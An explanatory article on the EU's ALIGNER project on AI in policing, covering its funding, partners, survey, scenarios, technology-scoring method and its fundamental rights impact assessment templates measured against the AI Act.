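# ALIGNER: the EU project on AI roadmaps for policing and law enforcement

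## What ALIGNER was and what it was asked to do

ALIGNER (Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Policing and Law Enforcement) was a European research project about AI and the police. It ran from October 2021 to September 2024, and Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, funded it. Seven organisations, three of them police forces, studied how criminals might use AI, what European police wanted from it, and how police could use it while respecting fundamental rights. Their main product was a roadmap, a set of recommendations to policymakers and researchers that they first issued after a year and then kept updating.

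The EU contributed about EUR 1.5 million to ALIGNER under grant agreement 101020574. Of that, EUR 123,000 was for Bavaria, according to BayFOR's *EU project ALIGNER*, a page from the Bavarian agency that helped the Munich police with the application. The project was small: spread evenly over seven partners and three years, the grant comes to around EUR 70,000 per partner per year. CORDIS's *The security Europe*, the project's official page in the EU's database of funded research, lists ALIGNER as a "coordination and support action". The EU uses that term for grants that pay for networking, studies and recommendations rather than for building technology. The partners produced reports, methods and templates, but no software.

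### The call

The EU usually awards research money through calls, in which the European Commission publishes a topic describing the work it wants and groups of organisations submit competing proposals. ALIGNER's topic, SU-AI01-2020, opened on 12 March 2020 and closed on 27 August, according to Ideal-ist's copy of the official page, *Developing a research roadmap regarding Artificial Intelligence in support of Law Enforcement*. Five groups applied. The Commission had set aside EUR 1.5 million and suggested that each proposal request about that much, which left room for one winner.

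CORDIS's *Developing a research roadmap regarding Artificial Intelligence in support of Law Enforcement* contains the brief. The Commission wanted a roadmap for law enforcement agencies (LEAs), meaning police forces and other public bodies that prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime. The roadmap had to identify what these agencies need from AI in their daily work, now and later, and where the major research gaps lie. It also had to describe the challenges in fighting crime and improving cybersecurity, the approaches that might be desirable, and what Europe would have to set up for testing and evaluation. Finally, it had to address how to prevent criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, or at least limit the damage.

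Applicants also had to promise recommendations that they would update continuously, and at least every six months. These had to cover which AI technologies could help police and how, the legal and ethical restraints that applied, and the risks and protective measures. The Commission asked applicants to support them with real-life police scenarios, examples and evidence. ALIGNER scheduled its roadmap for month 12 and every six months after that, but its separate policy recommendations only once a year, according to the list of deliverables on CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Policing and Law Enforcement*.

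The Commission built three expected benefits of police AI into the brief:

- **Proactive policing**, a move from reacting to crimes to anticipating them.
- **Data analysis**, which would connect scattered pieces of information, reveal criminal patterns and join up the work of separate agencies.
- **Identity checks**, which would help police to detect, target and intercept people.

The Commission called these benefits "potential" but did not ask whether AI delivers them, for example whether forecasting software reduces crime. Applicants did have to report restraints and risks, so a project could conclude that a particular tool was too dangerous to use.

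Two of the three benefits are closely related to the strongest objections to police AI. Casaburo (2024), a legal researcher on the project, and Irina Marsh raise some of these objections in *Ensuring fundamental rights compliance and trustworthiness of law enforcement AI systems*. They argue that software that labels people as likely offenders can lead police to investigate and question them without reasonable suspicion, and that facial recognition in public places can discourage people from expressing lawful opinions, particularly minority ones. Both worked for ALIGNER partners, so the project's own researchers warned about applications that the Commission had presented as benefits.

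### The partners and their objectives

The Commission expected the winning group to include security practitioners, researchers, civil society organisations and police. BayFOR names seven partners.

Daniel Lückerath of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, coordinated ALIGNER. Sources differ about which Fraunhofer institute was in charge. The funding adviser BayFOR names the Institute for Applied Information Technology. Fraunhofer's own publication repository lists Lückerath at the Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) in its entry for *Assessing AI Technologies for LEA Use*, a book chapter by Casaburo, Jarlsbo and colleagues (2024). IAIS is very probably right, because an employer's record of where its staff work is better evidence than BayFOR's summary.

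That chapter also gives an idea of what the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) contributed. Mathilde Jarlsbo of FOI wrote it with three co-authors, and it covers how ALIGNER judged whether an AI technology was promising for police and what risks came with it. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, provided the legal expertise. Casaburo was responsible for mapping the legal and ethical landscape and developing the project's rights assessment, according to a speaker biography from Efus, a European network on urban security. Marsh worked for CBRNE Ltd, a British company, which later contributed the rights assessment to European and international work on technical standards.

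The Basque, Munich and Swedish police were full partners in the project from the start. They also sat on an advisory board of law enforcement practitioners, as CORDIS's *A roadmap for AI technology in law enforcement* records, so they gave their view of what police need in both roles.

None of the seven partners is a civil society organisation. Civil society had seats on the project's other advisory board, which it shared with researchers, industry professionals and ethicists. The Commission evidently found this sufficient, since it funded the proposal. But police forces were partners in the project, which gave them a stronger position than civil society had as an adviser.

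The partners set themselves seven objectives:

1. Get police, policymakers, researchers, industry and civil society talking about how AI is changing crime.
2. Identify which capabilities European police need to improve.
3. Find and assess AI technologies that could improve them.
4. Identify the ethical, social and legal implications of police AI.
5. Identify ways to prevent the criminal use of AI, with the help of a taxonomy of AI-supported crime.
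6. Identify what policy and research the field needs.
7. Turn all of this into a roadmap, step by step, and maintain it.

The first objective, as worded above, follows the project's official page. In the final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the partners describe it as communication between "state representative bodies", including police, investigators and IT analysts, and leave out civil society. Their account of the workshops in the same report does include civil society, so the narrower wording may just be loose drafting.

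Almost all of ALIGNER's seven objectives are to identify something, and none commits the project to changing what a police force buys or does. This is normal for a coordination and support action, but it means the partners could meet all seven without affecting policing.

### The sister projects: popAI and STARLIGHT

ALIGNER's topic, SU-AI01-2020, was one of three in a call worth EUR 20 million, according to the summary in Welcomeurope's *Horizon 2020*. The other two topics led to popAI and STARLIGHT, and the Commission told applicants for ALIGNER's topic to interact continuously with both. The budgets and proposal counts below come from Ideal-ist.

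| | ALIGNER | popAI | STARLIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | SU-AI01-2020 | SU-AI03-2020 | SU-AI02-2020 |
| Planned EU budget for the topic | EUR 1.5 million | EUR 1.5 million | EUR 17 million |
| Proposals for the topic | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Type of grant | Coordination and support | Coordination and support | Innovation action |
| Duration | October 2021 to September 2024 | October 2021 to September 2023 | October 2021 to January 2026 |
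| Main task | Roadmap and recommendations | Public concerns, ethics and trust | AI tools for police |

STARLIGHT received most of the money, more than twelve times ALIGNER's grant. The Commission asked for working AI tools for police, protection of those tools against attack, and a platform where police could access them, according to the topic text in Ideal-ist's *Secure and resilient Artificial Intelligence technologies, tools and solutions*. The French atomic and alternative energy commission, CEA, coordinated the project. Sheffield Hallam University's *Hallam helps law enforcement agencies use Artificial Intelligence against high priority threats* (2021) reports that STARLIGHT launched with 52 partners, 15 of them police and public bodies, and EUR 18.8 million from the Commission.

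STARLIGHT's partners worked in six-month development cycles, each led jointly by a police force and a technical partner, according to their report for the period to March 2024, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. They chose six areas of use, including counter-terrorism, child sexual exploitation and the protection of public spaces. By the end they had developed or improved more than 70 tools, according to CORDIS's *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*. One of these, the Dark Web Monitor, collects and classifies illicit content so that analysts can focus on the most serious threats. Another helps to forecast suspicious movements from location data, an example of the anticipatory policing in the Commission's brief.

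popAI dealt with people's attitudes. Its topic, which Ideal-ist's *Human factors, and ethical, societal, legal and organisational aspects* reproduces, was for an analysis of the concerns that citizens and police have about AI, followed by approaches that would overcome those concerns and "stimulate the acceptance of AI tools". The Commission wanted solutions that complied with fundamental rights, but here too it started from the position that acceptance was the goal.

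Thirteen organisations from eight member states took part. One of them, the European Citizen Action Service (ECAS), describes the work in its *Recommendations towards a safe use of AI tools in the security domain* (2024). popAI's researchers searched the internet for citizens' views on AI in policing, crowdsourced opinions and proposed solutions, and held "policy labs" in which police, NGOs, policymakers and academics discussed concrete cases. Participants' recommendations included having independent bodies review biometric identification and monitor predictive policing, and fully banning systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnic origin, gender or sexual orientation.

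The three projects had different tasks, but their work overlapped a good deal. STARLIGHT was meant to build tools, popAI to consult the public, and ALIGNER to work out with experts what police and lawmakers should do next. popAI's final report on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, lists a taxonomy of police AI and a roadmap to 2040 among the project's objectives. ALIGNER had its own roadmap and its own study of ethics and law. popAI also set out to prepare a European AI hub for police, and *Law enforcement to fight AI-related crime with AI solutions*, also on CORDIS, lists creating one among STARLIGHT's goals.

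All three projects were in contact. ALIGNER's partners say their advisory boards connected them to more than 30 research projects, including popAI and STARLIGHT. popAI's partners planned their hub so that it could add new tools and services from ALIGNER and STARLIGHT after popAI ended. These are the projects' own accounts. They establish that the three coordinated but give little detail about what any of them did differently as a result.

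### The legal terms

ALIGNER's work on rights rests on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Since 2009, the Charter has bound member states when they apply EU law. The rights it protects include the presumption of innocence, equality, free expression, private life and personal data. Casaburo lists the conditions under which governments may limit these rights: the limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, serve a genuine public interest or protect the rights of others, and be proportionate. Fighting crime is a genuine public interest, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that this alone does not justify interfering with a right. A police force that wants to scan faces in a crowd therefore has to show more than that the scan might help catch someone.

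The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems. It bans some uses and attaches duties to others according to risk. The Act allows a **high-risk** system only under listed duties, such as risk management and a check that the system conforms to the rules. Casaburo describes police AI as either prohibited or high-risk under the Act. This is a little too sweeping, because the Act lists the police uses that count as high-risk, and ordinary office software doesn't count just because police use it. But the list does include many of the uses that raise the hardest questions about rights.

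The EU adopted the Act in May 2024, about four months before ALIGNER ended, so for most of the project the partners were giving advice about a law whose final text they did not have. Lückerath told CORDIS that they had been preparing their recommendations "while the EU AI Act was being developed and discussed in parallel".

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a **deployer**, and one that develops the system or puts it on the market a provider. If the Munich police bought a face-matching program, the police would be the deployer and the vendor the provider, and each would have its own duties. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including police forces, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must work out whose rights the system could harm and what they will do about it. The ALIGNER Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment,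 or AFRIA, is a pair of templates that the project wrote to help police forces do this.

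## What police and experts told the project: survey, workshops and scenarios

ALIGNER's partners gathered most of their evidence through an online survey of law enforcement staff in the project's first year and eight workshops with police and outside experts. They used what they heard to choose which crimes and technologies to study.

### The 2022 survey

The survey of practitioners and professionals in policing and law enforcement ran from May to August 2022. Casaburo reports that 22% of respondents did not use AI at all in their work and another 30% used it very little. As reasons, 24% named institutional or technical obstacles, such as a barely digitalised force, complex procurement or a lack of good training data. The other 76% named societal, legal or ethical obstacles, and 49% referred specifically to fundamental rights and ethics.

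Casaburo does not say how many people answered the survey or how the project found them. The results are cited to the second version of the roadmap, *Research Roadmap for AI in Support of Law Enforcement and Policing* (Lückerath, Wischott and Casaburo, 2023). With a random sample of 50 people, the 52% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 people it would be about 7. But people usually choose whether to answer an online survey, and those who answer one about AI may well be unusually interested in it or unusually worried, which a larger sample would not correct. The percentages also count people, not police forces, so ten replies from one force would count as much as single replies from ten others.

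British researchers with a similar problem were more cautious. For the Police Foundation's *Policing and artificial intelligence* (2025), they sent a survey to the chief information officers of all 43 police forces in England and Wales and received nine responses. They could not be sure that the nine were representative, so they did not analyse the results quantitatively. They also interviewed 18 police leaders, policymakers and people from industry and civil liberties groups. ALIGNER's survey may have had far more than nine respondents, but without the number and the selection method, its percentages are best read as the views of one group of interested professionals in 2022, not as an estimate for European police.

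The 76% is also hard to interpret. The two groups of reasons add up to 100%, so the project evidently placed each respondent in only one, although a force can lack both training data and a legal basis. An officer who names "fundamental rights" as an obstacle could mean that the technology is dangerous, that the law is too strict, or that nobody at the station knows what the law allows. Casaburo takes the answers as concerns about AI and calls them "more than justified". That reading is reasonable, but the percentages are equally consistent with the other two, and each would call for a different remedy. A template for assessing rights would help most where officers don't know what the law allows.

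CEPOL, the EU's agency for law enforcement training, found a different gap at around the same time. It reports that its assessment of training needs for 2022 to 2025 ranked digital skills and the use of new technologies first among missing core capabilities. This doesn't contradict ALIGNER's survey, since an agency that asks about training will naturally hear about skills. But the finding makes it unlikely that legal and ethical doubts were the only important obstacle for police.

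The figures on use are almost certainly out of date. The survey closed about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most respondents would have had no general-purpose chatbot to report. The better recent evidence comes from Britain, which is outside the EU. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that British forces are increasingly adopting AI tools, including language models, and that the government is setting up a national centre for AI in policing.

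### The advisory boards and workshops

The partners set up a Law Enforcement Agency Advisory Board and a Scientific, Industrial and Ethical Advisory Board to advise them throughout the project. Together the boards had more than 60 members, according to the partners' final report on CORDIS. The boards' links to other research projects gave the partners access to people who knew the subject, but someone who researches police AI for a living is more likely than the average citizen to think that police should have it. The sister project popAI covered ordinary citizens' opinions.

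The partners count eight workshops in the final report. CORDIS's feature article on the project describes only four, one for each of four themes. Eight is probably right, since it comes from the formal account that the partners owed the Commission, and the article may simply have grouped the workshops. Their subjects included:

- scenarios for criminal use of AI, and how such use might develop
- scenarios for police use of AI
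- the legal and ethical implications, especially those of the AI Act
- the capabilities that police need to improve
- technical and organisational risks, including cybersecurity
- recommendations for policy and further research

The final report does not give attendance figures or describe disagreements among the participants, so readers cannot tell how many participants supported a workshop result. It could be a view that nearly everyone shared, or one that two confident people put forward and nobody opposed.

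### The scenarios and the scenario cards

Workshop discussions about "AI and crime" can easily drift, so the partners gave participants specific situations to discuss. They first developed an archetypical "world scenario", a general picture of the future, and then chose topics for more specific scenarios within it. CORDIS lists among the project's deliverables a report on the method, which was meant to describe every scenario systematically and identify needs, consequences and recommendations from a practitioner's point of view.

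Four of the scenarios concern criminals:

1. Disinformation and social manipulation with AI.
2. AI-enabled cybercrime against individuals.
3. AI-enabled cybercrime against organisations.
4. AI-enabled cars, robots and drones.

Others concern the police themselves. One is about how AI could support municipal policing, and another describes a future police force that has built AI deeply into its everyday work.

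For each scenario, the partners looked for suitable AI technologies, assessed their risks and summarised the findings on **scenario cards**. Each card covers one technology and lists its risks, how actively people are developing it, and its Technology Readiness Level. EU research programmes use this scale to rate maturity from 1 (scientists have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has been shown to work in real operation). For example, in a disinformation scenario, a police officer with no technical background could learn from a card whether software that detects faked video is still a laboratory prototype or something the force could buy next year, and what could go wrong with it.

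The partners planned to assess around 20 technologies in this way. The cards also went through a legal review, which Casaburo presented at an internal project workshop in April 2024, five months before the project ended (Casaburo, 2024, *Ethical and Legal Assessment of ALIGNER Scenario Cards*).

A short card suits busy readers, but the readiness level on it goes out of date quickly in a field like AI, and readers can easily mistake a high level for a recommendation. A face recognition system can be at level 9 and still make too many errors on a particular force's blurry camera footage, or be illegal for the force's intended use.

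### The taxonomy of AI-supported crime

The partners also produced a taxonomy that sorts AI-supported crimes into categories. Without shared categories, one police force might file a phone call with a cloned voice under fraud and another under cybercrime, and nobody could add up the cases or see whether they were increasing.

In the final report, the partners describe the taxonomy as "empirically validated against the needs of end users". Svahn, Casaburo and Jarlsbo, at least two of whom had worked on ALIGNER, later wrote an article on the subject, *The Misuse of AI Technologies in Criminal Activities: An Empirically Validated Taxonomy*. It appeared in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation* in December 2025, more than a year after the project ended.

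Validating the categories "against the needs of end users" establishes whether the people meant to use them find them helpful. This is worth doing, since police will ignore a scheme that does not suit their work, but it is a weaker test than most readers would expect from the word "empirically". A stronger test would have several officers independently sort a few hundred real cases, then measure how often they chose the same category and how many cases fitted none. The final report does not mention such a test.

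### What criminals have since done with AI

The scenarios were written when there was little criminal use of AI to observe. There is now more evidence, and it supports some scenarios better than others.

The evidence is strongest for cybercrime against individuals. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), a report for the British security and law enforcement communities, found that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially. The increase was clearest in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and romance scams. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) adds that AI removes barriers to entry into illicit markets, so people with little skill can commit crimes that used to require it.

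EDMO (2026), a European network that studies and counters disinformation, reports an assessment made at a 2025 meeting that AI-driven disinformation had become "structural" to the information environment because it is cheap, fast and increasingly realistic. This was the judgement of people whose job is to fight disinformation, and it doesn't measure how many people believed such content.

The evidence on attacks on organisations is more mixed. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, searched a commercial database of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. They found 12,707 threads and kept 163 conversations among 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. The contributors were increasingly curious about AI. Some tried to misuse legal tools and others to build criminal ones. Many also doubted that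 AI worked well enough, and worried about its effect on their business and whether using it would expose them.

Dupont and colleagues also warn against inflated figures, such as the claim in a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that 80% of ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, was now AI-enabled. Security professionals quickly debunked it. But Dupont and colleagues also cite the AI company Anthropic's analysis of how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used chatbots and AI agents to attack their targets and steal data, though the agents sometimes hampered the operation by making things up. The forum posts end in July 2025, and AI systems have become much better at this kind of work since then, so the offenders' doubts may not have lasted.

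These studies do not properly test the scenario on cars, robots and drones, because Burton and Dupont and colleagues looked only at online crime.

The scenarios pointed police in the right direction, but their categories are so broad that they could hardly have been wrong. For example, every victim of cybercrime is either an individual or an organisation. The scenario titles don't indicate which crimes would grow first, as a more precise forecast would have. They also don't mention that AI erodes trust in evidence, a problem that Bailo, Visconti and colleagues emphasise in their review of AI and criminal practice. Once anyone can fake a recording, a guilty defendant can more plausibly claim that a real one is fake.

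### How police score a technology

The partners built the AI Technology Impact Assessment so that police could rate how promising each technology that came up was. They adapted it from an existing method for deciding on technology investments. It covers **added value**, which is how much the technology would improve what the police can do, and **feasibility**, which is how likely it is to work as intended or advertised. Each participant scores the technology from 1 to 4 on six criteria for added value and eight for feasibility.

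In an ALIGNER workshop the scoring went like this:

1. Each participant held up one to four fingers for a criterion.
2. If the highest and lowest scores were more than one step apart, the people who had given them explained why.
3. Everyone voted again.
4. The group took the average. If people still disagreed significantly, the partners encouraged them to write down the strongest argument on each side.
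5. A grid turned the overall scores for added value and feasibility into a priority level from L1 to L6. The higher the level, the more the technology deserves research or investment.

**The scores and grid values in this example are invented.** Four officers assess software that detects faked video. On "need", three hold up 4, 4 and 3 fingers, but the fourth, who has never had a case with faked video, holds up 1. The gap is three steps, so they discuss it. A colleague describes a recent extortion case, the fourth officer moves to 3, and the average rises from 3.0 to 3.5. The averages for all 14 criteria are as follows, with 4 always the most favourable score.

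| Added value | Invented average | Feasibility | Invented average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 3.5 | Blocking factors | 3.0 |
| Comparative effectiveness | 3.0 | Comparative costs | 2.5 |
| Beneficial side effects | 2.0 | Reliability of cost estimate | 2.0 |
| Flexibility | 2.5 | Type of investment | 3.0 |
| Future proofness | 2.0 | Technical feasibility | 2.5 |
| Future additional potential | 2.0 | Usability | 3.5 |
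| | | Credibility | 2.5 |
| | | Acquisition and development incentives | 3.0 |
| **Overall** | **2.5** | **Overall** | **2.75** |

If the group weights the criteria equally and rounds to whole numbers, added value and feasibility both score 3. If the grid assigns L4 to that combination and L3 to an added value of 2 with a feasibility of 3, the software is placed at L4. If an anecdote about one case had not changed the fourth officer's mind, added value would have averaged 2.42 and rounded down to 2, and the software would have been placed at L3.

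The method still has value, probably most of all in the discussion, which brings out knowledge that only one person in the room has. A written record of the disagreement is also more useful to a police chief than a number alone. But the L-level is less exact than it looks, because an average treats all steps on a scale as equal. The partners describe the scales as ordinal and non-linear, meaning that the step from 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 3 to 4. Everyone can also see the raised fingers, and in an organisation with ranks, a junior officer may well vote differently the second time because of who disagreed rather than what they said.

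Averaging can also hide a disqualifying problem. A technology that scores 1 on "blocking factors" and 3 on the other seven feasibility criteria averages 2.75, the same as the video software, which rounds to 3. If the blocking factor is that the technology is illegal, the other seven scores are irrelevant, but they still raise the average. Police forces may choose how to combine the scores, so a careful force could stop the process when a technology scores 1 on this criterion.

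The partners report that they successfully validated the method with police, industry, civil society and researchers from their expert groups. As with the taxonomy, this shows that the participants found it workable, but it would take years of follow-up to learn whether technologies at L6 later serve police better than those at L3.

### Why rights come last

A technology with a significant score goes on to a separate **risk assessment**. The partners intended it to identify the unintended harm that AI could cause in police work and to support AI that makes the EU more resilient against old and new threats. They planned to build it by reviewing the known risks of developing AI first, and then the existing instruments for assessing such risks and the technical and organisational measures that reduce them. They developed it later than the scoring method. In their published description of the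 three assessments, they call it unfinished, but the deliverables on CORDIS include a report meant to cover the finished method and the results of applying it.

A technology goes on to AFRIA, the assessment of fundamental rights, only if both earlier assessments gave "significant scores". The partners' phrase is clear enough for usefulness but ambiguous for risk. If it means that the risk is high, technologies with low technical risk skip the rights check, although a reliable system can still be used to watch people who have done nothing wrong. If it means that the risk is acceptable, the most dangerous technologies drop out before anyone examines their effect on rights, which is much less worrying. Either way, where Article 27 of the AI Act requires a rights assessment, a police force must carry one out whatever the earlier scores were.

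Police have good practical reasons to leave rights until the end. A proper assessment takes a team with legal, technical and operational expertise, and assembling one for a tool that nobody wants would be a waste. The assessment also depends on details that are unknown at the start. Casaburo stresses that police must assess a system for a fixed purpose and fixed circumstances, including what triggers its use, how often, on whom and where. Using face recognition to identify a body raises very different questions from using it to scan a demonstration, and workshop participants discussing "face recognition" as an emerging technology can't answer both sets. The order also satisfies the AI Act, which requires the assessment only before first use.

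The L-level is supposed to guide research and investment, so a technology may already have attracted money and enthusiasm before a lawyer looks at it. People who have spent two years on a tool tend to ask how to make it acceptable rather than whether they should have it.

The sequence also removes alternatives too early. One of Casaburo and Marsh's guidelines for police is to deploy technologies that improve security and do less damage to rights than the other available solutions. To follow it, a force has to compare the options' effects on rights while it still has several. Suppose one tool scores L5 and scans everyone in a square, while another scores L2 and searches only the footage of a reported crime. If the force drops the second tool after the first round, the rights assessment can only cover the more intrusive tool and possible safeguards for it.

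This mattered less within the project than it would in a police force, because the partners discussed law and ethics in the workshops and had the scenario cards reviewed. A force that adopts only the three assessments doesn't get those discussions. It would do better to start with two quick questions, whether the law bans this use and whether something less intrusive would work, and to leave the full rights assessment until it knows how it would use the tool.

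## The fundamental rights impact assessment for police AI

A police force fills in AFRIA's two templates after the assessments of an AI system's usefulness and technical risk, and before it first uses the system. In the first template, police identify how the system could harm people's rights and rate each risk. In the second, they record what they will do about those risks and rate them again. Casaburo and Marsh developed the templates and describe them in a 2024 article.

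Each AFRIA covers one system and one purpose, or several connected purposes, such as detecting and prosecuting the same offences. A force that wants to use face recognition both to find missing children and to catch shoplifters would probably need two assessments. A team of legal, technical and operational staff starts with a table of basic facts about the system, its purpose, the circumstances of use and the team. They update the assessment whenever the system or its use changes significantly.

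### The rights at stake

Casaburo and Marsh accept that police AI can affect virtually every right in the Charter. The first template has sections for the four groups of rights that they consider most at risk:

- **Presumption of innocence, effective remedy and fair trial.** A person whom software labels a likely offender may in practice have to prove the software wrong, although the burden of proof lies with the prosecution. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the defence can't properly challenge it in court.
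- **Equality and non-discrimination.** Police AI relies heavily on historical crime data, which is partly a record of what the police did. Crimes that nobody reported are missing from it, and past officers' biases are not.
- **Freedom of expression and information.** Monitoring social media posts can discourage lawful opinions in the same way as face recognition in public places.
- **Private life and personal data.** By combining several sources, AI can infer things that a person never disclosed. The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, also requires a legal basis for all the personal data that police process, however large the dataset, and sets stricter conditions for sensitive data such as religion or health.

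### Rating the risks

Each section of the first template has three columns. The first lists **challenges**, features of a system that could harm the right in question. In the second, police explain whether and how each challenge applies to their system. If a challenge doesn't apply, they must explain why in writing. They enter the risk level in the third column.

Most challenges are worded negatively, such as "There is no…" or "The AI system does not…". Casaburo and Marsh chose this wording to counter acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. An officer who agrees out of habit with "The system does not explain its results" records a problem that the team then has to deal with, whereas agreeing with "The system explains its results" would record a safe system. The wording does little to stop officers who want the tool from deliberately denying its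 problems.

To find the risk level, police rate the impact and the likelihood of each risk:

| | Impact on the people affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insignificant: no consequences | Rare: only in exceptional circumstances |
| 2 | Minor: small consequences | Unlikely: could happen, but probably won't |
| 3 | Moderate: some harm | Possible: could happen, and probably will |
| 4 | Major: significant harm | Likely: will probably happen in many or most circumstances |
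| 5 | Extreme: "significantly detrimental" harm | Almost certain: will happen in many or most circumstances |

A grid turns each pair of ratings into a result of low, limited, serious or critical. The upper levels are hard to tell apart, so two careful teams could easily rate the same harm differently.

In an earlier version of the matrix, police weighed the severity of a harm against the number of people affected. The new matrix uses likelihood instead, which fits the AI Act better because the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It also reflects the effect of safeguards, many of which make a harm less likely without reducing its severity or the number of people exposed to it.

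One drawback of the change is that the number of people affected is no longer assessed separately. Suppose a force scans 50,000 faces at a football match, and the software wrongly flags one person in 10,000 as wanted (both figures are invented). A false match is unlikely for any one spectator, but the force should expect about five per match, so the software will almost certainly flag somebody by mistake. Casaburo and Marsh define likelihood as the probability of the risk occurring, which could mean the probability for each person or the probability that at least one person is affected. In this example, the two readings put the risk at opposite ends of the scale. A force would do better to use the second reading and write the number of people next to the rating.

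### Reducing the risks

The second template has seven sections, one for each requirement for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. They cover human oversight, technical reliability, the handling of personal data, transparency, fair treatment, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Police work through seven columns or groups of columns in each:

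1. **Component:** one part of the requirement.
2. **Minimum standards:** measures that the force should try to put in place.
3. **Initial risk estimate:** the related challenges and their ratings, which the template carries over automatically from the first template.
4. **Additional mitigation measures:** how the force meets the standard, or will meet it, and how this makes the harm less severe or less likely.
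5. **Final assessment:** a second rating on the same matrix, with any further action needed.
6. **Responsible department.**
7. **Timeline.**

The last two columns are probably the most useful in daily work, because a promise to train officers is easy to forget unless a particular department has to keep it by a particular date.

### An example: predicting who will offend

Casaburo and Marsh illustrate the templates with a tool that predicts a person's risk of committing a crime. **All the details, entries and ratings below are invented.** A city police force wants to score every adult it has arrested for burglary. Each Monday, the software would use age, address and arrest record to estimate each person's risk of committing a burglary in the coming year, and officers would visit the 20 people with the highest scores.

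| Rights | Challenge | Evaluation | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence and fair trial | There is no way for people to contest their score | Applies: the force doesn't tell them they have one | Major | Almost certain | Critical |
| Equality | The system does not correct for uneven policing | Applies: police patrol two poor districts more, so they make more arrests there | Major | Likely | Critical |
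| Expression | There is no barrier to the use of people's lawful opinions | Does not apply: the software has access only to age, address and arrests | – | – | – |
| Private life and data | There is no time limit for keeping scores | Applies: scores stay on file indefinitely | Moderate | Likely | Serious |

Under "human oversight" in the second template, the force writes that a detective will review each score before anyone makes a visit. The force then lowers its rating of the likelihood of discriminatory visits from "likely" to "unlikely", which reduces the risk from critical to serious. The investigations department has to set up the reviews before the launch. Under "transparency", the force promises to tell people their scores and how to contest them.

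The lower rating for discrimination depends on detectives noticing unfair scores. But Casaburo and Marsh cite research which found that people overrule AI mainly when its results conflict with their stereotypes, so a detective who already distrusts people from the two poor districts is likely to let unfair scores for them stand. The force would have better grounds for "unlikely" if it first ran the software for six months without acting on the results and checked how often detectives corrected unfair scores.

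Casaburo and Marsh do not name a risk level at which a force must give up a tool. The force in the example still faces a serious risk of discrimination but could complete both templates and go ahead with the tool.

### The ban on some crime prediction

The invented tool is probably illegal. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

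The software in the example scores people by age, address and past arrests, with no facts linking them to a new burglary. The detective's review probably doesn't help, because it comes after the score and the detective has no facts about a new crime either. The force could reply that arrests are verifiable facts, and the Act does classify some tools for assessing reoffending risk as high-risk rather than banning them. That reply is weak where an arrest never led to a conviction. The case would be different if detectives had already found stolen goods in a suspect's flat and used software to help assess whether the suspect was involved in other burglaries.

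A force should therefore settle whether the ban applies before it opens the templates, because even a rating of "low" would not make a banned tool legal.

Some critics wanted a much wider ban. While the Act was still a draft, the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials (2022) argued that safeguards could not fix such systems. It said that they build in discrimination by judging individuals by the groups they most resemble, and that acting on a prediction undermines the presumption of innocence. Statewatch's 2025 report *New technology, old injustice* adds that most of the police prediction systems it covers use historical data and lead to over-policing of marginalised communities. Both groups are campaigners, but Casaburo and Marsh, who want police to be able to use AI, describe the same problem with the data. The problem also affects tools that the ban does not cover, such as software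 that predicts where burglaries will happen rather than who will commit them.

### What Article 27 requires

The duty to assess fundamental rights was one of the most contentious parts of the AI Act, according to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University. The Commission's proposal did not include it, and the European Parliament added it later. As adopted in 2024, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies to public bodies and some private deployers. Casaburo and Marsh revised AFRIA after the final text of the Act appeared, and match it to the six required elements as follows:

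| Article 27(1) | Part of AFRIA |
|---|---|
| (a) how the force will use the system | Preliminary table |
| (b) for how long and how often | Preliminary table |
| (c) which groups of people it is likely to affect | Preliminary table |
| (d) the specific risks of harm to them | First template |
| (e) human oversight | Second template |
| (f) what the force will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Second template |

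The match is good except at (f), which covers what happens once harm has occurred. Casaburo and Marsh describe the second template as a way to mitigate risks, which mostly means preventing harm. A complaints procedure would fit naturally in the section on accountability, since that requirement includes redress. But a hurried team could fill the template with preventive measures without saying where a wrongly accused person can complain.

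Article 27 also involves a step that the templates do not cover. After the assessment, the force should notify the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, according to the recital that Springlex (2024) reprints. Casaburo and Marsh do not mention this step, so a force that relied on their article alone could miss it. But AFRIA includes risk levels and a second rating after mitigation, neither of which Article 27 requires.

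### The alternatives from Europol and INTERPOL

Europol, the EU's police agency, and CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, developed the twelve Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI), which include legality, explainability, independence, and enforceability and redress. A police force assesses itself against them with a questionnaire, which produces an "AI Accountability Agreement" that the force can show to others. Sheffield Hallam University's *Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI)* reports that the developers consulted more than 6,000 citizens in 30 countries, far more people than ALIGNER's expert groups included.

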